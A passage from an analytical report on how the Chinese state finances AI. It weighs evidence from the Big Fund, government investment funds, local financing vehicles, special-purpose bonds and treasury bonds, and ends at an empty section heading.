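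Ebrahimi then tested whether state-owned enterprises followed the Big Fund. Enterprises carrying out a central plan might be expected to buy shares in a company soon after the fund did. For each company the fund had invested in, Ebrahimi compared state-owned enterprises' share of all investment over the year with their share in the three months after the fund's purchase. On average, their share fell by 25% in 2021, rose by 8% in 2022 and fell by 11% in 2023, so there was no consistent pattern.

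Ebrahimi looked at AMEC, one of the most important companies in the fund's portfolio, to answer the possible objection that the government told the enterprises to avoid companies that already had central money. The state-owned shareholders all moved in the same direction after only four of 11 changes in the fund's stake, or 36%. That is about what independent decisions would produce, since two investors who bought or sold at random would agree half the time and three would agree a quarter of the time.

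This is useful evidence against treating all state money as the product of one plan, but it has limits. Only a few companies received Big Fund money in any year, so one unusual case could change the average. A three-month window would miss an enterprise that needed six months to approve a purchase. A list of the ten largest shareholders leaves out smaller stakes, and Ebrahimi could not separate out investments by local governments. The main limitation is that the test covers only share purchases in a single industry, so state-owned enterprises could ignore the Big Fund and still follow central instructions about what to build or which chips to buy.

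The subsidy figures are less reliable than the share figures. When an unlisted company had published only one number, such as its profit, Ebrahimi estimated the rest from the average ratios of listed companies. This may work reasonably well for the industry as a whole, but Ebrahimi warns that it is not accurate for individual companies.

### Matching government funds to AI firms

Of these studies, the one by Martin Beraja and colleagues comes closest to measuring state money for AI. It traces government funds' investment to the companies that receive it, and found that 23% had gone to AI-related firms. Tracing the money this way matters because the funds' own totals can count it several times. When a national fund invests in a regional one, and the regional one in a third, adding up their capital counts the same money at every level. Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*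 puts the capital of 2,178 government funds at 7.7 trillion yuan at the end of 2024. That figure includes infrastructure partnerships and counts committed capital, which may not have been paid in.

Beraja and colleagues combined two Chinese databases of venture investment with Tianyancha, a service that compiles company registrations. Every Chinese company has to register a description of its business, and the researchers searched these descriptions for AI-related keywords. Unlike published accounts, registrations also cover small, unlisted companies in every province. But companies describe their own business, and may include plans they never carry out. The descriptions also don't show how much of a company's business involves AI, so a camera maker with one AI product can look the same as a company that only trains models.

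The results suggest that public and private money are closely linked. According to SCCEI's summary, 4,115 AI firms received both between 2000 and 2023, and the government fund invested first in 71% of these cases. Government funds were more spread out than private ones and more active in poorer provinces, probably in part because many had to invest locally. They tended to choose firms that had produced less software, although these firms then grew faster. An analyst who looked only at the well-known AI companies in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen would therefore miss a good deal of the state's investment.

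The firm counts are hard to reconcile, however. SCCEI reports that the 4,115 firms make up 52% of government funds' portfolios and 27% of private funds' portfolios. If those are shares of AI firms, about 7,900 AI firms received government money and about 15,200 received private money. The second figure exceeds the total number of AI firms the researchers identified, which SCCEI puts at a little over 9,000 in its summary. The percentages may refer to sums of money, or the counts may use different definitions of an AI firm.

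### Bank of America's forecast for 2025

In June 2025, Bank of America forecast that China would invest between $84 billion and $98 billion in AI that year, or roughly 600 to 700 billion yuan. Tech Wire Asia (2025) reports that up to 400 billion yuan of this would come from the government and 172 billion from internet companies. Telecoms operators and special-purpose bonds would supply the rest. The forecast gives a single figure for government investment in AI, which none of the studies based on company accounts does.

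The 400 billion yuan figure is an investment bank's forecast, made halfway through the year, not a count of money spent. Tech Wire Asia's article does not give the bank's method, including which budgets, funds or state companies it counted and how it separated AI from other technology. The bank's full report may explain this to its clients, but nobody can check the figure from the article alone.

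The forecast's "government" label is also misleading, because it lists special bonds and the state-owned telecom operators separately, although the bonds are government borrowing. If the total reached 700 billion yuan, these two sources would supply about 128 billion, and state spending in the broad sense would be up to 528 billion. The operators' figures make the 128 billion plausible. China Mobile and China Telecom together invested roughly 43 billion yuan in computing in 2025, which leaves about 85 billion for China Unicom and the bonds.

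The 400 billion is harder to account for. The central government spent 387.7 billion yuan on science and technology of every kind in 2025, so the bank must have included a great deal of other money, possibly from local budgets, investment funds and state bank loans. The figure could therefore include shares that the state may later sell, loans that companies must repay, or unmet targets. It is reasonable to cite as one bank's expectation of the scale of investment, but not as a baseline for measuring later growth.

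### Why the totals cannot be converted or added

The IMF's estimate of 4% of GDP can't be used to work out support for AI, because the study values support for favoured sectors as a whole and gives no basis for choosing an AI share. In 2026, 4% of GDP is about 5.9 trillion yuan, so an AI share of 1% would give 59 billion yuan and a share of 10% would give 590 billion. Kennedy told The Wire China that China supports "hundreds of industries". *Red Ink* includes case studies of aluminium and electric vehicles, and AI firms are scattered across software, electronics, telecoms and other industries. CSET's AI shares can't be used instead, since they describe research grants, and there is no reason to expect the same proportion in cheap land or bank loans.

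Even if analysts knew exactly what share of these subsidies went to AI, they would not know how much was spent on AI. Subsidy totals measure the advantage a company receives, which can be far smaller than what it spends. If a bank lends 10 billion yuan for a computing centre at one percentage point below the market rate, a subsidy estimate includes the 100 million yuan saved in interest each year, not the 10 billion yuan cost of the centre. If an operator builds a centre from its own revenue without any special advantage, the estimate includes nothing. A very large state-directed AI effort could therefore add little to the measured total.

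Adding the different estimates together would not fill these gaps, because many of them cover the same money:

| Figures added together | Money that could count twice |
|---|---|
| CSIS and Garcia-Macia and colleagues | Direct subsidies, tax breaks and cheap credit |
| CSIS and SCCEI | Investments by government funds |
| Ebrahimi and SCCEI | Big Fund investments in firms that also count as AI-related |
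| Tech Wire Asia's forecast total and the operators' computing investment | All of the operators' AI investment |
| Operators' computing investment and share purchases in chip designers | Chips that an operator buys from a company in which the state has invested |

Estimates of state support also overlap with the company spending it helps fund. In the research deduction example, China Mobile's accounts would include 100 million yuan of research spending, and an estimate like the IMF's would include a tax benefit of 25 million. Adding the two gives 125 million, although the company spent only 100 million and the state in effect paid for a quarter of it.

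## 2023–2026: The financing vehicles are closed or relabelled

China's central government has been closing the channel that carried most off-budget local borrowing. In 2023 it fixed a list of LGFVs, which local governments must clear by the end of June 2027. Chen (2026) reports in *China's Pace of Shutting Down Local Gov’t Financing Vehicles Speeds Up* that the number of LGFVs fell by 92% between March 2023 and September 2026. But a company that leaves the list can continue as an ordinary state-owned enterprise, and some local state-owned companies now sell bonds to pay for AI computing. The clean-up could therefore reduce hidden spending on technology or move it to companies that no longer count as LGFVs.

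### Swapping hidden debt for official bonds

In November 2024 the central government announced a package to deal with hidden debt. *As China’s Hidden Local Debts Shrink, a New Challenge Emerges* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts the package at 12 trillion yuan. Most of it is 10 trillion yuan of official bonds that local governments can sell between 2024 and 2028. A province sells a bond and passes the money to a city, which pays it to the company that owes the hidden debt. When the company repays its lenders, its debt falls and the government's official debt rises by the same amount. The new bonds have longer terms and lower interest rates. Chen's *多名官员因虚假化债或新增隐性债务被问责，释放什么信号？* (2026) cites an official estimate that 6 trillion yuan of them will save about 600 billion yuan in interest.

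Hidden debt fell from 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023 to 10.5 trillion a year later and 6.5 trillion at the end of 2025. Over the same two years, official local government debt rose from 40.7 trillion to 54.8 trillion. Local governments' total debt, hidden and official, therefore grew from 55.0 trillion to 61.3 trillion yuan.

A swap pays for nothing new, so bond sales can overstate new spending. The rating agency China Chengxin counts about 3.7 trillion yuan of bonds for debt relief in 2025, or 36% of all the bonds that local governments sold that year (*2025年城投行业“十大”热词盘点*, 2026). They include 1.37 trillion yuan of new special-purpose bonds for which local governments did not publish the usual project documents. China Chengxin thinks this money may have gone to existing projects or topped up the government fund budget. Without those documents, analysts cannot check whether any of it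 paid for technology.

### How a company leaves the list

The central government's list covers the LGFVs that existed on 31 March 2023, as Ding (2026) explains in *城投转产投虚实*. A company on the list gets help to renew its existing debts but faces strict limits on new borrowing. Xu Yanyan (2026), in *城投“退平台”倒计时七个月*, gives the three conditions for leaving:

- The company has no hidden debt left.
- It has stopped raising money on the government's behalf.
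- It has cleared its operating debt, meaning what it owes lenders on its own account, or at least two-thirds of those creditors agree to the exit.

Because of the last condition, a company can leave the list while still owing a great deal of money.

Cheng and colleagues cite an estimate that the list originally had around 18,000 companies. If that is right, about 1,400 remained in September 2026. Officially, the list had shrunk by 74% by the end of 2025, so nearly a fifth of the original companies left in the following nine months. The National Audit Office put the fall by the end of 2025 at more than 82%, according to the financial news agency Cailian Press in *新一轮国资国企改革启幕* (2026). The two bodies may define an exit differently. Neither percentage separates companies that shut down from those that merged or simply changed status.

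The official results for operating debt are harder to interpret. China's central bank governor put this debt at 14.8 trillion yuan at the end of 2024. Chen's *全国融资平台数量降了九成多，什么信号？* (2026) reports that it fell by 79% between March 2023 and June 2026. Yet an analyst at S&P Global Ratings told Xu Yanyan that LGFV debt was still growing by about 4% a year. Both could be true if the official figure covers only companies still on the list, because a company's debt would then drop out of the figure when its creditors agreed to let it leave, even if it had repaid nothing. Some of the fall is probably real, since local governments have also restructured debts and sold assets.

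China also disputes the IMF's estimates of total LGFV debt. According to the Atlantic Council's *Beijing extends and pretends to deal with its mountain of local government debt*, the IMF used a figure of 58 trillion yuan in 2025, while China's IMF representative gave 44 trillion and objected that the IMF had counted some debts twice. Even the lower figure is about three times the 14.8 trillion yuan of operating debt.

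### Exits without independence

Many companies that left the list still depend on the government. A study by the rating agency Lianhe, cited by Xu Yanyan, found that former LGFVs that sell bonds rely heavily on subsidies and that city-building assets make up more than 30% of their total assets. *China's LGFVs Face Test of Survival After Debt Cleanup* (Cheng, 2026) also finds that their ability to operate as businesses has mostly lagged behind their exit from the list.

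There is some evidence of real change. The economist Luo Zhiheng examined the accounts of 2,168 LGFVs for *城投转型的进展与困难* (2026). Public-service work fell as a share of their income. Land and government building projects fell as a share of their assets, while long-term shareholdings in other companies rose. Luo concludes that the old business is shrinking before a new source of profit has taken its place.

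Accounts can also make a company look more independent than it is. China Chengxin warns of "fake transformation", in which an LGFV uses data to meet regulators' tests. For example, a company might have its traffic or parking records appraised and add their value to its assets. In December 2025, the Ministry of Finance and three regulators told companies not to put appraised values of data directly into their accounts. By June 2026, applications to sell securities backed by data assets had also stopped.

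Operating debt raises a similar problem. An employee of an LGFV in the Yangtze delta told Xu Yanyan that many companies had made their debt look commercial by repackaging assets and bringing in cash flow from elsewhere, although the underlying assets had not changed. The legal position is also open to interpretation. Xu Yanyan writes that only the company has to repay operating debt, whereas Cheng and colleagues describe it as debt for which local governments still have some responsibility. Reclassifying a loan from "hidden" to "operating" debt changes a city's official obligations without changing what the loan paid for.

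New types of company can also take over an LGFV's work. Caixin Global's *Chinese Local Governments Risk Replicating Mistakes of LGFVs* (2025) reports that local governments have set up more culture and tourism companies, some of which help them get around borrowing limits. Luo told Chen that regulators should keep monitoring cities after an exit, because a city could revive an LGFV's old role through a new or related company.

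### The cases published in September 2026

On 11 September 2026 the Communist Party's discipline commission and the Ministry of Finance jointly published six cases of misconduct over hidden debt. The ministry had published such cases before, including 12 in 2025, but never together with the commission. Yicai's *两部门联合通报六起地方政府隐性债务追责问责典型案例* (2026) gives the details.

| Place | What happened | Amount (million yuan) |
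|---|---|---|
| Yibin, Sichuan | A district LGFV paid companies subsidies in advance on the district's behalf | 3,770 of new hidden debt |
| Weinan, Shaanxi | Two public hospitals borrowed money and lent it to a redevelopment group's subsidiary | 100 of new hidden debt |
| Yinchuan, Ningxia | A bridge company diverted debt-relief money to running costs and other uses | 1,800 falsely reported as repaid |
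| Jiujiang, Jiangxi | A company repaid hidden debt with new bonds and money from two other companies | 1,000 falsely reported as repaid |
| Jieshou, Anhui | A company repaid 42 million of the 182 million it received for the purpose, but reported the full sum | 140 falsely reported as repaid |
| Bijie, Guizhou | The city's party secretary let debt grow and the city met only 20% of its 2024 target | – |

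The Yibin case is the most relevant to technology spending. Lan Hongbin, then head of a development zone, approved subsidies for companies the zone wanted to attract and let an LGFV pay the subsidies in advance. A city could support an AI company this way without the subsidy appearing in that year's budget. Yicai names neither the companies nor their industry, so the case shows how the method works but is not evidence of hidden AI spending.

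It also shows how late such spending can come to light. Lan made the decisions in 2020 and 2021, at least five years before the public notice. In Weinan the delay was shorter, but the borrower was a hospital. Anyone who searched only LGFV accounts would have missed the loan, and a bank that checked only the hospitals could have misjudged where the money was going, as the Yicai editor Qin Xin'an points out in *中纪委亮剑隐性债务追责，不容把化债当“数字游戏”* (2026).

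The Jiujiang case replaced hidden debt with company debt, whereas the official swap replaces it with debt that the government openly takes on. In Jiujiang, 839 million yuan came from a company's own bonds, so the debt would have disappeared from the hidden-debt figures while the local state sector still owed most of it.

The false repayments in the table total 2.94 billion yuan, less than 0.04% of the official fall in hidden debt. These six cases alone are therefore no reason to reject the official figure, but they do not show how common false repayment is, because the authorities chose them as warnings.

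### From city builder to industrial investor

LGFVs across China have replaced "urban construction" in their names with "industrial investment" or "asset operation". Ding describes this as an attempt to get back into the bond market, but also finds that many local governments now pay more attention to serving local industry. Jining in Shandong and Lianyungang in Jiangsu have gone further and moved businesses into new industrial investment groups, according to Cailian Press.

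Regulators have tried to stop companies from changing only in appearance. In *债券金身不破，非标持续出险* (2026), S&P's Chinese rating agency describes three tests that stock exchanges reportedly introduced in May 2026 for local investment companies that want to sell bonds. A company needs an average return on assets above 1%, positive operating cash flow in the last full year, and no major asset reorganisation in the previous 12 months. The last test makes it harder for a city to assemble a profitable-looking company just before a bond sale. Of 124 companies that sold their first bonds between March and June, only 28 met all three tests.

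Other rules from 2026 target the same kind of evasion. In April the State Council's office banned local governments from presenting their own projects as company investments to avoid the approval process for public projects. It also told counties that they should generally not set up new government investment funds, and it prohibited fund investments that are really loans. In July the interbank bond market reportedly stopped companies on the list and their industrial investment subsidiaries from adding to their bond debt.

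Companies that pass the tests can sell technology-innovation bonds. The central bank and the securities regulator promoted these bonds in May 2025 by opening a "technology board" in the bond market. Xinhua's *中 과학기술 혁신 채권 248조원 육박* (2026) reports that issuers sold 1,240 of them between the start of 2026 and 19 August, raising 1.21 trillion yuan, 26% more than in the same period of 2025. The issuers include private companies, venture capital firms and financial institutions, so former LGFVs account for only part of the total.

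The label is also a poor guide to what a bond pays for. In July 2026 a state-owned investment group in Xishan, a district of Wuxi in Jiangsu province, sold a 200-million-yuan technology-innovation bond. *全国首单！北交所私募并购科创债落地锡山* (2026), from the local outlet Ziniu News, reports that the money was to buy Honghui New Materials, a listed maker of vinyl chloride resins. The purchase may help the district's industrial plans, but it mainly changes who owns an existing chemical company.

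### The bond for a "token" factory in Wuxi

Another Wuxi bond is directly linked to AI. In June 2026 the city's party secretary told officials to list projects in fields including AI data centres and "tokens", according to 钛媒体's *无锡：聚焦AIDC、Token等前沿赛道 分层分类梳理项目清单、建立推进机制*. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process, and a token factory is a computing centre that runs models and sells their output.

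By early August, a state-owned company in Wuxi's high-tech zone had sold a 600 million yuan bond on the Shanghai Stock Exchange. *全国首单Token算力工厂科创债券落地无锡* (胡, 2026) describes it as China's first technology-innovation bond for a token factory. The five-year bond pays 2.03%, or about 12 million yuan a year in interest. Investors offered to buy 3.1 times the amount available. Most of the money is for a project run by another company, Wuxi Suihong Huachuang Technology.

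The bond's label is unusually clear, so an analyst can learn the seller, amount, purpose and recipient without looking at a budget. But the seller placed the bond privately with professional investors, so the public has no right to the full documents. 胡 does not say whether Suihong Huachuang receives the money as a loan or in return for shares, or how much of it will pay for chips.

As with an LGFV's bonds, no government budget has to include the 600 million yuan. Outsiders also cannot confirm whether the seller was ever an official LGFV, because the list of LGFVs is not public. If it was, this bond is LGFV borrowing under a new label. Otherwise, the bond was never part of the LGFV totals, and their decline does not measure this kind of spending.

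*Token工厂迈入2.0* (美通社, 2026), Suihong Huachuang's October 2026 publicity for an upgraded token factory, lists Huawei and China Mobile among its keywords. If China Mobile uses or supplies the factory, a wider count could include the same capacity twice.

Local state companies in Wuxi have also put money into AI through funds. Enflame, which designs AI chips, listed in Shanghai on 11 September 2026. Its investors include a fund backed by Wuxi's Xidong New Town and another linked to the state investment group of Xinwu district, according to *燧原科技明日上市，谁是大赢家？* (China Securities Journal, 2026). The Xidong fund bought shares in 2023 and again in 2024.

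### The rating agencies' advice on computing

Rating agencies advise former LGFVs to be careful about such projects. In April 2026 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for more investment in six kinds of network, including computing. The rating agency Dagong considers water, underground pipes and logistics a better fit than computing for most of these companies, because they already own related assets and know the work (*“六张网”与城投转型系列之一*, 2026).

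Dagong recommends that financing vehicles entering computing keep to supporting facilities and applications. They could provide land and power for a computing centre, maintain its buildings and cooling systems, or run software for an industrial park. County companies should be especially cautious because many have weak cash flow. The companion paper, *“六张网”与城投转型系列之二* (2026), explains that computing needs steady customers, a sufficient energy allowance and specialist staff, and that equipment can quickly become outdated. Unlike a little-used road, which remains usable for decades, an AI chip without customers loses much of its value within a few years.

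Dagong's advice concerns credit risk and is not evidence of what companies do. The Wuxi bond already goes further by helping to finance the factory itself. If most companies follow the advice, their AI spending will be hard to recognise, because it will appear in their accounts as land, electrical equipment and building maintenance while another company buys the chips.

Dagong also warns against using company debt for public services that the budget ought to pay for. Many LGFVs were set up to do this, and the pressure to do it has grown. Local governments' income from land sales fell by 26% in the first ten months of 2026, to 1.85 trillion yuan, so they have less money to pay their companies. The rating agency Fitch expects governments to keep supporting these companies but to favour the most important ones.

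### A narrower channel and a less visible one

The evidence that the old channel is closing is strongest for bonds. Between January and 25 November 2026, LGFVs repaid 515 billion yuan more in bonds than they raised, compared with 50 billion in the same period of 2025, according to Wind data cited by Xu Yanyan. An industry source told Cailian Press that LGFVs in 18 provinces were using all their new bonds to repay old ones. LGFVs in that position can hardly use bonds to pay for a computing centre.

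These figures depend on which companies count as LGFVs. Wang Jiachun (2026), in *城投转型*, also uses Wind data but gives a net outflow of 578 billion yuan for 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the 50 billion up to late November. Wang puts outstanding LGFV bonds at 9.4 trillion yuan in March 2026, while China Chengxin's figure for May, reported by Cailian Press, is 15 trillion. If a data company removes former LGFVs from its list, its total for LGFV bonds will fall even if none have been repaid.

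Technology-innovation bonds do not appear to have replaced all of the lost borrowing. Sales up to 19 August were about 247 billion yuan higher than a year earlier. Even if former LGFVs had accounted for the whole increase, it would be less than half of LGFVs' net repayments of 515 billion yuan. The comparison is rough because it sets gross sales up to August against net repayments up to November.

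Bank lending is a more likely substitute, and it leaves fewer public records. The S&P analyst told Xu Yanyan that bank loans now make up more than half of the debt of companies on the late-2023 list, compared with 30–40% in the past. Restrictions on bonds may reduce total borrowing while making the remaining borrowing harder to trace.

The evidence suggests that the closures are real for roads, land clearance and other city works, particularly in poor counties. It is much weaker evidence about AI, which was never more than a small part of what LGFVs built. A city with good credit can cut its borrowing for roads by billions of yuan and still fund a 600 million yuan token factory. From the start of 2026 to June, 311 companies declared themselves independent of government financing. At least 132 of them were in Zhejiang and Jiangsu, two rich provinces where AI projects are easier to finance.

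Some technology spending that once went through LGFVs therefore probably continues as ordinary company investment, although there is no figure for how much. Falling LGFV debt is not evidence that local governments are spending less on AI. The growing shareholdings that Luo found in LGFV accounts could include AI chip designers, but they could just as well be in resin makers or water companies.

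## 2024–2026: Government bonds begin to pay for computing centres and technology funds

While the central government was closing LGFVs, it gave local governments more freedom in using special-purpose bonds. On 25 December 2024, the State Council's General Office published new rules for these bonds in Document 52. Cheng (2025), in *Adjustments in Local Government Special Bonds System*, describes the rules as the biggest change to the system in ten years. Local governments can now use special bonds for a wider range of technology projects, and several have used them to put money into investment funds. The central government also pays for some AI infrastructure with its own ultra-long treasury bonds. All of this borrowing is officially recorded, but the records do not give a total for AI.

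### What Document 52 changed

Before Document 52, a project could receive special bond money only if it belonged to an approved field. *Negative list steers special bonds to crucial projects* (Zhang, 2024) reports that there were 11 such fields by November 2024. "New infrastructure" was already one of them, so a computing centre could qualify in principle. Document 52 replaced the approved fields with a list of forbidden uses, and any project not on the list can apply.

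The list excludes projects with no income, government offices, vanity projects, theme parks, and property development other than affordable housing and land purchases. Local governments also may not spend the money on wages, pensions, running costs or debt interest, according to Xinhua's *China to better leverage local government special-purpose bonds to support economy* (2024). These rules exclude a laboratory that earns nothing but allow a computing centre that charges its customers to apply.

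Document 52 expanded the list of fields in which bond money can be used as project capital, adding infrastructure for information technology and other emerging industries, and infrastructure for computing equipment. It also allowed each province to use up to 30% of its project bonds as capital, up from 25%.

This second change could matter more for hidden spending than the first. A province that sells 100 billion yuan of bonds for projects can now use 30 billion as capital instead of 25 billion. If projects need 20% capital, the extra 5 billion supports 25 billion yuan of construction, of which 20 billion can come from bank loans that no government budget records. But Cheng also reports that local governments have been reluctant to use bonds this way because auditors check such projects closely.

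Repayment rules also loosened. Under the 2017 rules, each project had to earn enough to repay its own bond. Caixin (2025) reports that local governments may now cover a shortfall with budget subsidies or with income from other special bond projects. A city can therefore keep paying for a computing centre that has too few customers, but part of the centre's cost will then appear later as a subsidy, possibly in a different budget from the bond.

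Document 52 also let ten provincial-level governments approve their own projects without central review: Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Anhui, Fujian, Shandong, Hunan, Guangdong and Sichuan. The Xiong'an New Area, a planned city in Hebei, received the same power. In April 2026 the central government added Hebei, Jiangxi, Hubei and Chongqing. The aim was to get money to projects faster, and the need was clear by the autumn. Investment in fixed assets fell 7.2% in the first eight months of 2026, according to 观点新媒体's *财政部、发改委扩大专项债自审自发试点* (2026), although investment in high-tech industries rose 5.2%.

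Local approval does not by itself make the bonds less visible. Fujian, one of the first ten provinces allowed to approve their own projects, still published a table of the land purchases that its bonds paid for in 2026. The risk is that a province eager to build will check its own projects less strictly. Misuse also occurred under central review. According to Cheng, a 2020 audit of 145.3 billion yuan of special bond money in Shandong found that 2.9 billion, or 2%, had been used improperly. In Henan, auditors found that 3.4 billion yuan had been misused in several cities and counties.

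### How the 2026 quota divides

The central government did not set a share for technology or computing in the 4.4 trillion yuan quota for 2026. The closest substitute is 曹's breakdown of the 1.67 trillion yuan of new bonds that provinces had sold by 20 June.

| Field | Billion yuan | Share of new special bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal works and industrial parks | 514.5 | 30.8% |
| Transport | 373.7 | 22.3% |
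| Public services | 244.5 | 14.6% |
| Other | 239.0 | 14.3% |
| Land purchases | 151.8 | 9.1% |
| Shantytown redevelopment | 54.0 | 3.2% |
| Farming, forestry and water | 34.3 | 2.0% |
| Bonds without project papers | 22.8 | 1.4% |
| Energy | 10.4 | 0.6% |
| New infrastructure | 7.9 | 0.5% |
| Remaining fields | 19.4 | 1.2% |

If "new infrastructure" received the same share of the whole quota, it would get about 21 billion yuan in 2026. That is about a quarter of the 81 billion yuan that the three telecoms operators planned to invest in computing. AI computing could receive less than this, or much more if industrial parks and the "other" category include computing centres. Since Document 52, a project no longer has to belong to an approved field to get money, so officials have less reason to label it precisely.

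In 2025 Shanghai divided 9.57 billion yuan of special bond money among 17 projects, according to a municipal government bond table. Rail lines, each with a name and a route, received 8.32 billion. The third-largest sum, 900 million yuan, went to the "New Pujiang project". The table describes it only as an "industrialisation project" supervised by the city's state-asset regulator, and does not identify the industry or the company. There is no sign that the project involves AI, but the table does not rule it out.

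Land purchases received 19 times as much as new infrastructure. The central government stopped bonds for land purchases in 2019 and allowed them again in October 2024, mainly so that cities could buy back idle plots and support the property market. Sales of these bonds in the first half of 2026 were 49% higher than a year earlier. Shanghai alone sold 41.4 billion yuan of them, more than five times the national figure for new infrastructure.

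Debt relief and overdue bills take up a much larger share of special bonds in other counts than in the table. Yicai's *Chinese Localities Sell USD177 of Bonds in August* (2026) uses data from Qiye Yujingtong, which monitors corporate and government debt. Local governments sold about 2.9 trillion yuan of new special bonds between January and August, of which about 2 trillion was for building projects. The other 0.9 trillion, or 31%, mainly replaced hidden debt, paid overdue bills to companies and supported existing partnerships with private investors.

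The proportion was similar in 2025, when China Chengxin counted 1.37 trillion yuan of new special bonds without project documents, or 31% of that year's quota. Multiplying the full quota by any estimated AI share would therefore overstate AI spending from these bonds by nearly half, because almost a third of the money does not pay for identifiable projects.

Provinces also sell bonds to refinance old debt, and these are not counted in the 4.4 trillion yuan. The plan for 2026 included 2 trillion yuan to replace hidden debt, and provinces had sold 1.63 trillion of that by 20 June. Another 800 billion a year comes out of the quota for new special bonds, as S&P's Chinese rating agency explained when the government announced the programme in 2024. Together these make 2.8 trillion yuan, the same figure that Yicai's *China’s Local Gov’t Bond Sales Top Last Year’s Total* (2026) gives for bonds that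 had replaced hidden debt by the end of November. By then, local governments had sold almost 10.4 trillion yuan of bonds of all kinds, and more than 60% of the money had repaid existing debt, which left at most about 4 trillion for anything new.

Computing became a more explicit use of the bonds in the autumn. On 9 October the Ministry of Finance released 550 billion yuan of local governments' unused borrowing limits from earlier years. 中财网's *5500亿地方债结存限额落地 基层保障+新基建双轮驱动* (2026) reports that 300 billion was for general bonds to help counties with basic services. The other 250 billion was for special bonds, mostly in the provinces with the largest economies, to pay for the six networks that the Politburo had prioritised in April. 中财网's *新质生产力落地加速 六张网+AI+财政5500亿共振* (2026) lists these as computing, water, power, telecoms, logistics and underground pipes.

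The ministry's announcement, as 中财网 reports it, does not divide the 250 billion yuan among the six. There is no reason to expect an equal split, which would give computing about 42 billion yuan, five times what "new infrastructure" received in the first half of the year. Pipes and waterworks are easier for most local governments to build. The release is a sign of official priorities, but it is not yet evidence of spending on computing.

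### Special bonds for investment funds

Money from special bonds can reach AI companies more directly through government investment funds. Between June and November 2025, nine localities announced plans to sell 52 billion yuan of special bonds to add to funds for early-stage technology companies. *Chinese Local Gov’ts Sell USD7.4 Billion of Special Bonds* (Chen, 2025) describes two of them. Shenzhen planned to sell 6.5 billion yuan of ten-year bonds on 24 November and hand the money to its investment fund. Anhui had already sold bonds, with most of the money going to Hefei Venture Capital, an investor in the provincial capital.

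These plans amount to little more than 1% of a year's quota, but they are large compared with the 7.9 billion yuan for new infrastructure. If the 52 billion yuan supplied the usual 20% to 30% of the funds' capital, the funds would have 173 to 260 billion yuan in total. This range is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because government funds often miss their targets.

Wu Zhiwu of the rating agency CSCI Pengyuan told Chen that slower tax revenue growth had pushed local governments to look for new ways to pay for their funds. Special bonds cost less than bank loans or money from insurers. Investors in the bonds get their money back whether or not the companies succeed, so the government is freer to choose investments and the bonds have the highest credit rating, AAA. An investor in Shenzhen's bond has to judge the city's finances but has little need to know which start-ups the fund will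 buy into.

When Shenzhen sells the bond, the money goes to the fund, which may not have chosen its investments yet. This is largely why the bond papers do not name the companies that eventually receive the money. Trial rules on government investment funds from January 2026 require each fund's founding plan to name the industries it will invest in, which must be ones the state encourages, but the plan does not have to name companies. The fund may then put the money into smaller funds run by other managers, as Shanghai's funds did in January 2026, which adds another layer between the bond and the company.

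The documents for the Tianjian Lake office park in Zhengzhou itemise its costs, including the "intelligent systems". If the same money had gone into a fund, they could have described only the fund's strategy.

Bonds for funds also fit poorly with the original idea that a project's own income would repay a special bond. Rent from an office park is uncertain, but accountants can compare it with rents nearby. A fund for young companies earns money when it sells successful investments, and nobody can forecast that with much confidence before the fund has picked the companies. The bonds' terms of 10 to 20 years give the funds time, but the local government still has to repay the bonds if the investments fail.

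The 52 billion yuan should not all be counted as support for AI, because Chen describes the funds as supporting early-stage technology in general, which could include medicine, new materials or space. If AI-related firms received the 23% share that Beraja and colleagues found, the bonds would supply them with about 12 billion yuan over several years. The true share may well be higher now that AI is a national priority, but researchers cannot know it until they can trace the funds' investments.

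### Special bonds without project papers

Local governments issue some new special bonds without the usual project documents. They sold about 171.9 billion yuan of these bonds in the first quarter of 2026, 54.7 billion yuan more than a year earlier, according to *一季度发行超1.1万亿元 专项债资金投向何处* (贺 and 郭, 2026). These bonds made up about 15% of all new special bonds in the quarter.

Most published descriptions of these bonds are a single phrase, either "construction of existing projects" or "included in the management of government funds". Neither phrase identifies a place, a builder or an industry, so anyone looking for hidden spending on AI would naturally be suspicious of these bonds.

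The best explanation is that the bonds mainly pay construction bills that governments owe, as Wen Laicheng, a professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics, told 贺 and 郭. Wang Feng of the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics also expected most of the money to go to overdue bills and a smaller part to unfinished projects. Policy supports their view, since the Ministry of Finance intends the 800 billion yuan a year from the quota to go to overdue bills, and the government's 2026 work report called for a greater effort to pay companies what they are owed.

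This is good but indirect evidence of the bonds' purpose. Both professors inferred the use of the money from policy and the state of local finances, since there are no project papers to check. An overdue bill might also be money a city owes to the company that built its data centre. The bond would then pay for AI infrastructure that was built earlier, and a count of completed data centres would already include it.

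Estimates of this category's size depend heavily on who classifies the bonds. 贺 and 郭 count 171.9 billion yuan sold by local governments by the end of March, but 曹, who uses a different data company, counts only 22.8 billion by 20 June. Most of the 149 billion difference is probably in the 239 billion that 曹 lists as "other". If so, an analyst who looked in "other" for unusual technology projects would find mostly unpaid bills.

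### Treasury bonds for AI infrastructure

*China Issues Second Batch of Key Projects for 2026* (Zhu, 2026) reports that 800 billion of the year's 1.3 trillion yuan of ultra-long special treasury bonds is for 1,459 key national projects. Another 200 billion is for replacing old equipment, and the government had allocated all of it by early July.

Computing became a candidate for special bond funding in 2025, when the National Data Administration, which regulates data, announced that it would make full use of the bonds for data infrastructure. The Star's *China earmarks special bonds for data infrastructure* lists computing facilities, networks, security, and data-sharing systems as the four parts of the plan. In April 2026 the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, included AI infrastructure in a batch of 336 projects that received 216.8 billion yuan.

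That batch also paid for underground pipes, transport along the Yangtze, farmland and universities. Zhu gives no separate sum for AI, and the average of 645 million yuan per project is little help because a computing centre and an irrigation scheme can differ in cost by a factor of a hundred. The batch shows that central borrowing pays for some AI infrastructure, but its total is only a very loose upper limit on the amount.

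Yicai reports that most of the money from these bonds goes to local authorities. A single computing centre could therefore combine a treasury bond, a special bond and bank loans. It could also receive money from the policy banks. China Daily's *New financial tool spurs tech projects* (2025) reports that the 500 billion yuan programme these banks launched in 2025 supported more than 2,300 projects, mainly in technology and urban renewal. The projects cost about 7 trillion yuan in total, 14 times what the programme supplied. According to 曹, the programme grew to 800 billion yuan in 2026.

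### The reported 2 trillion yuan plan

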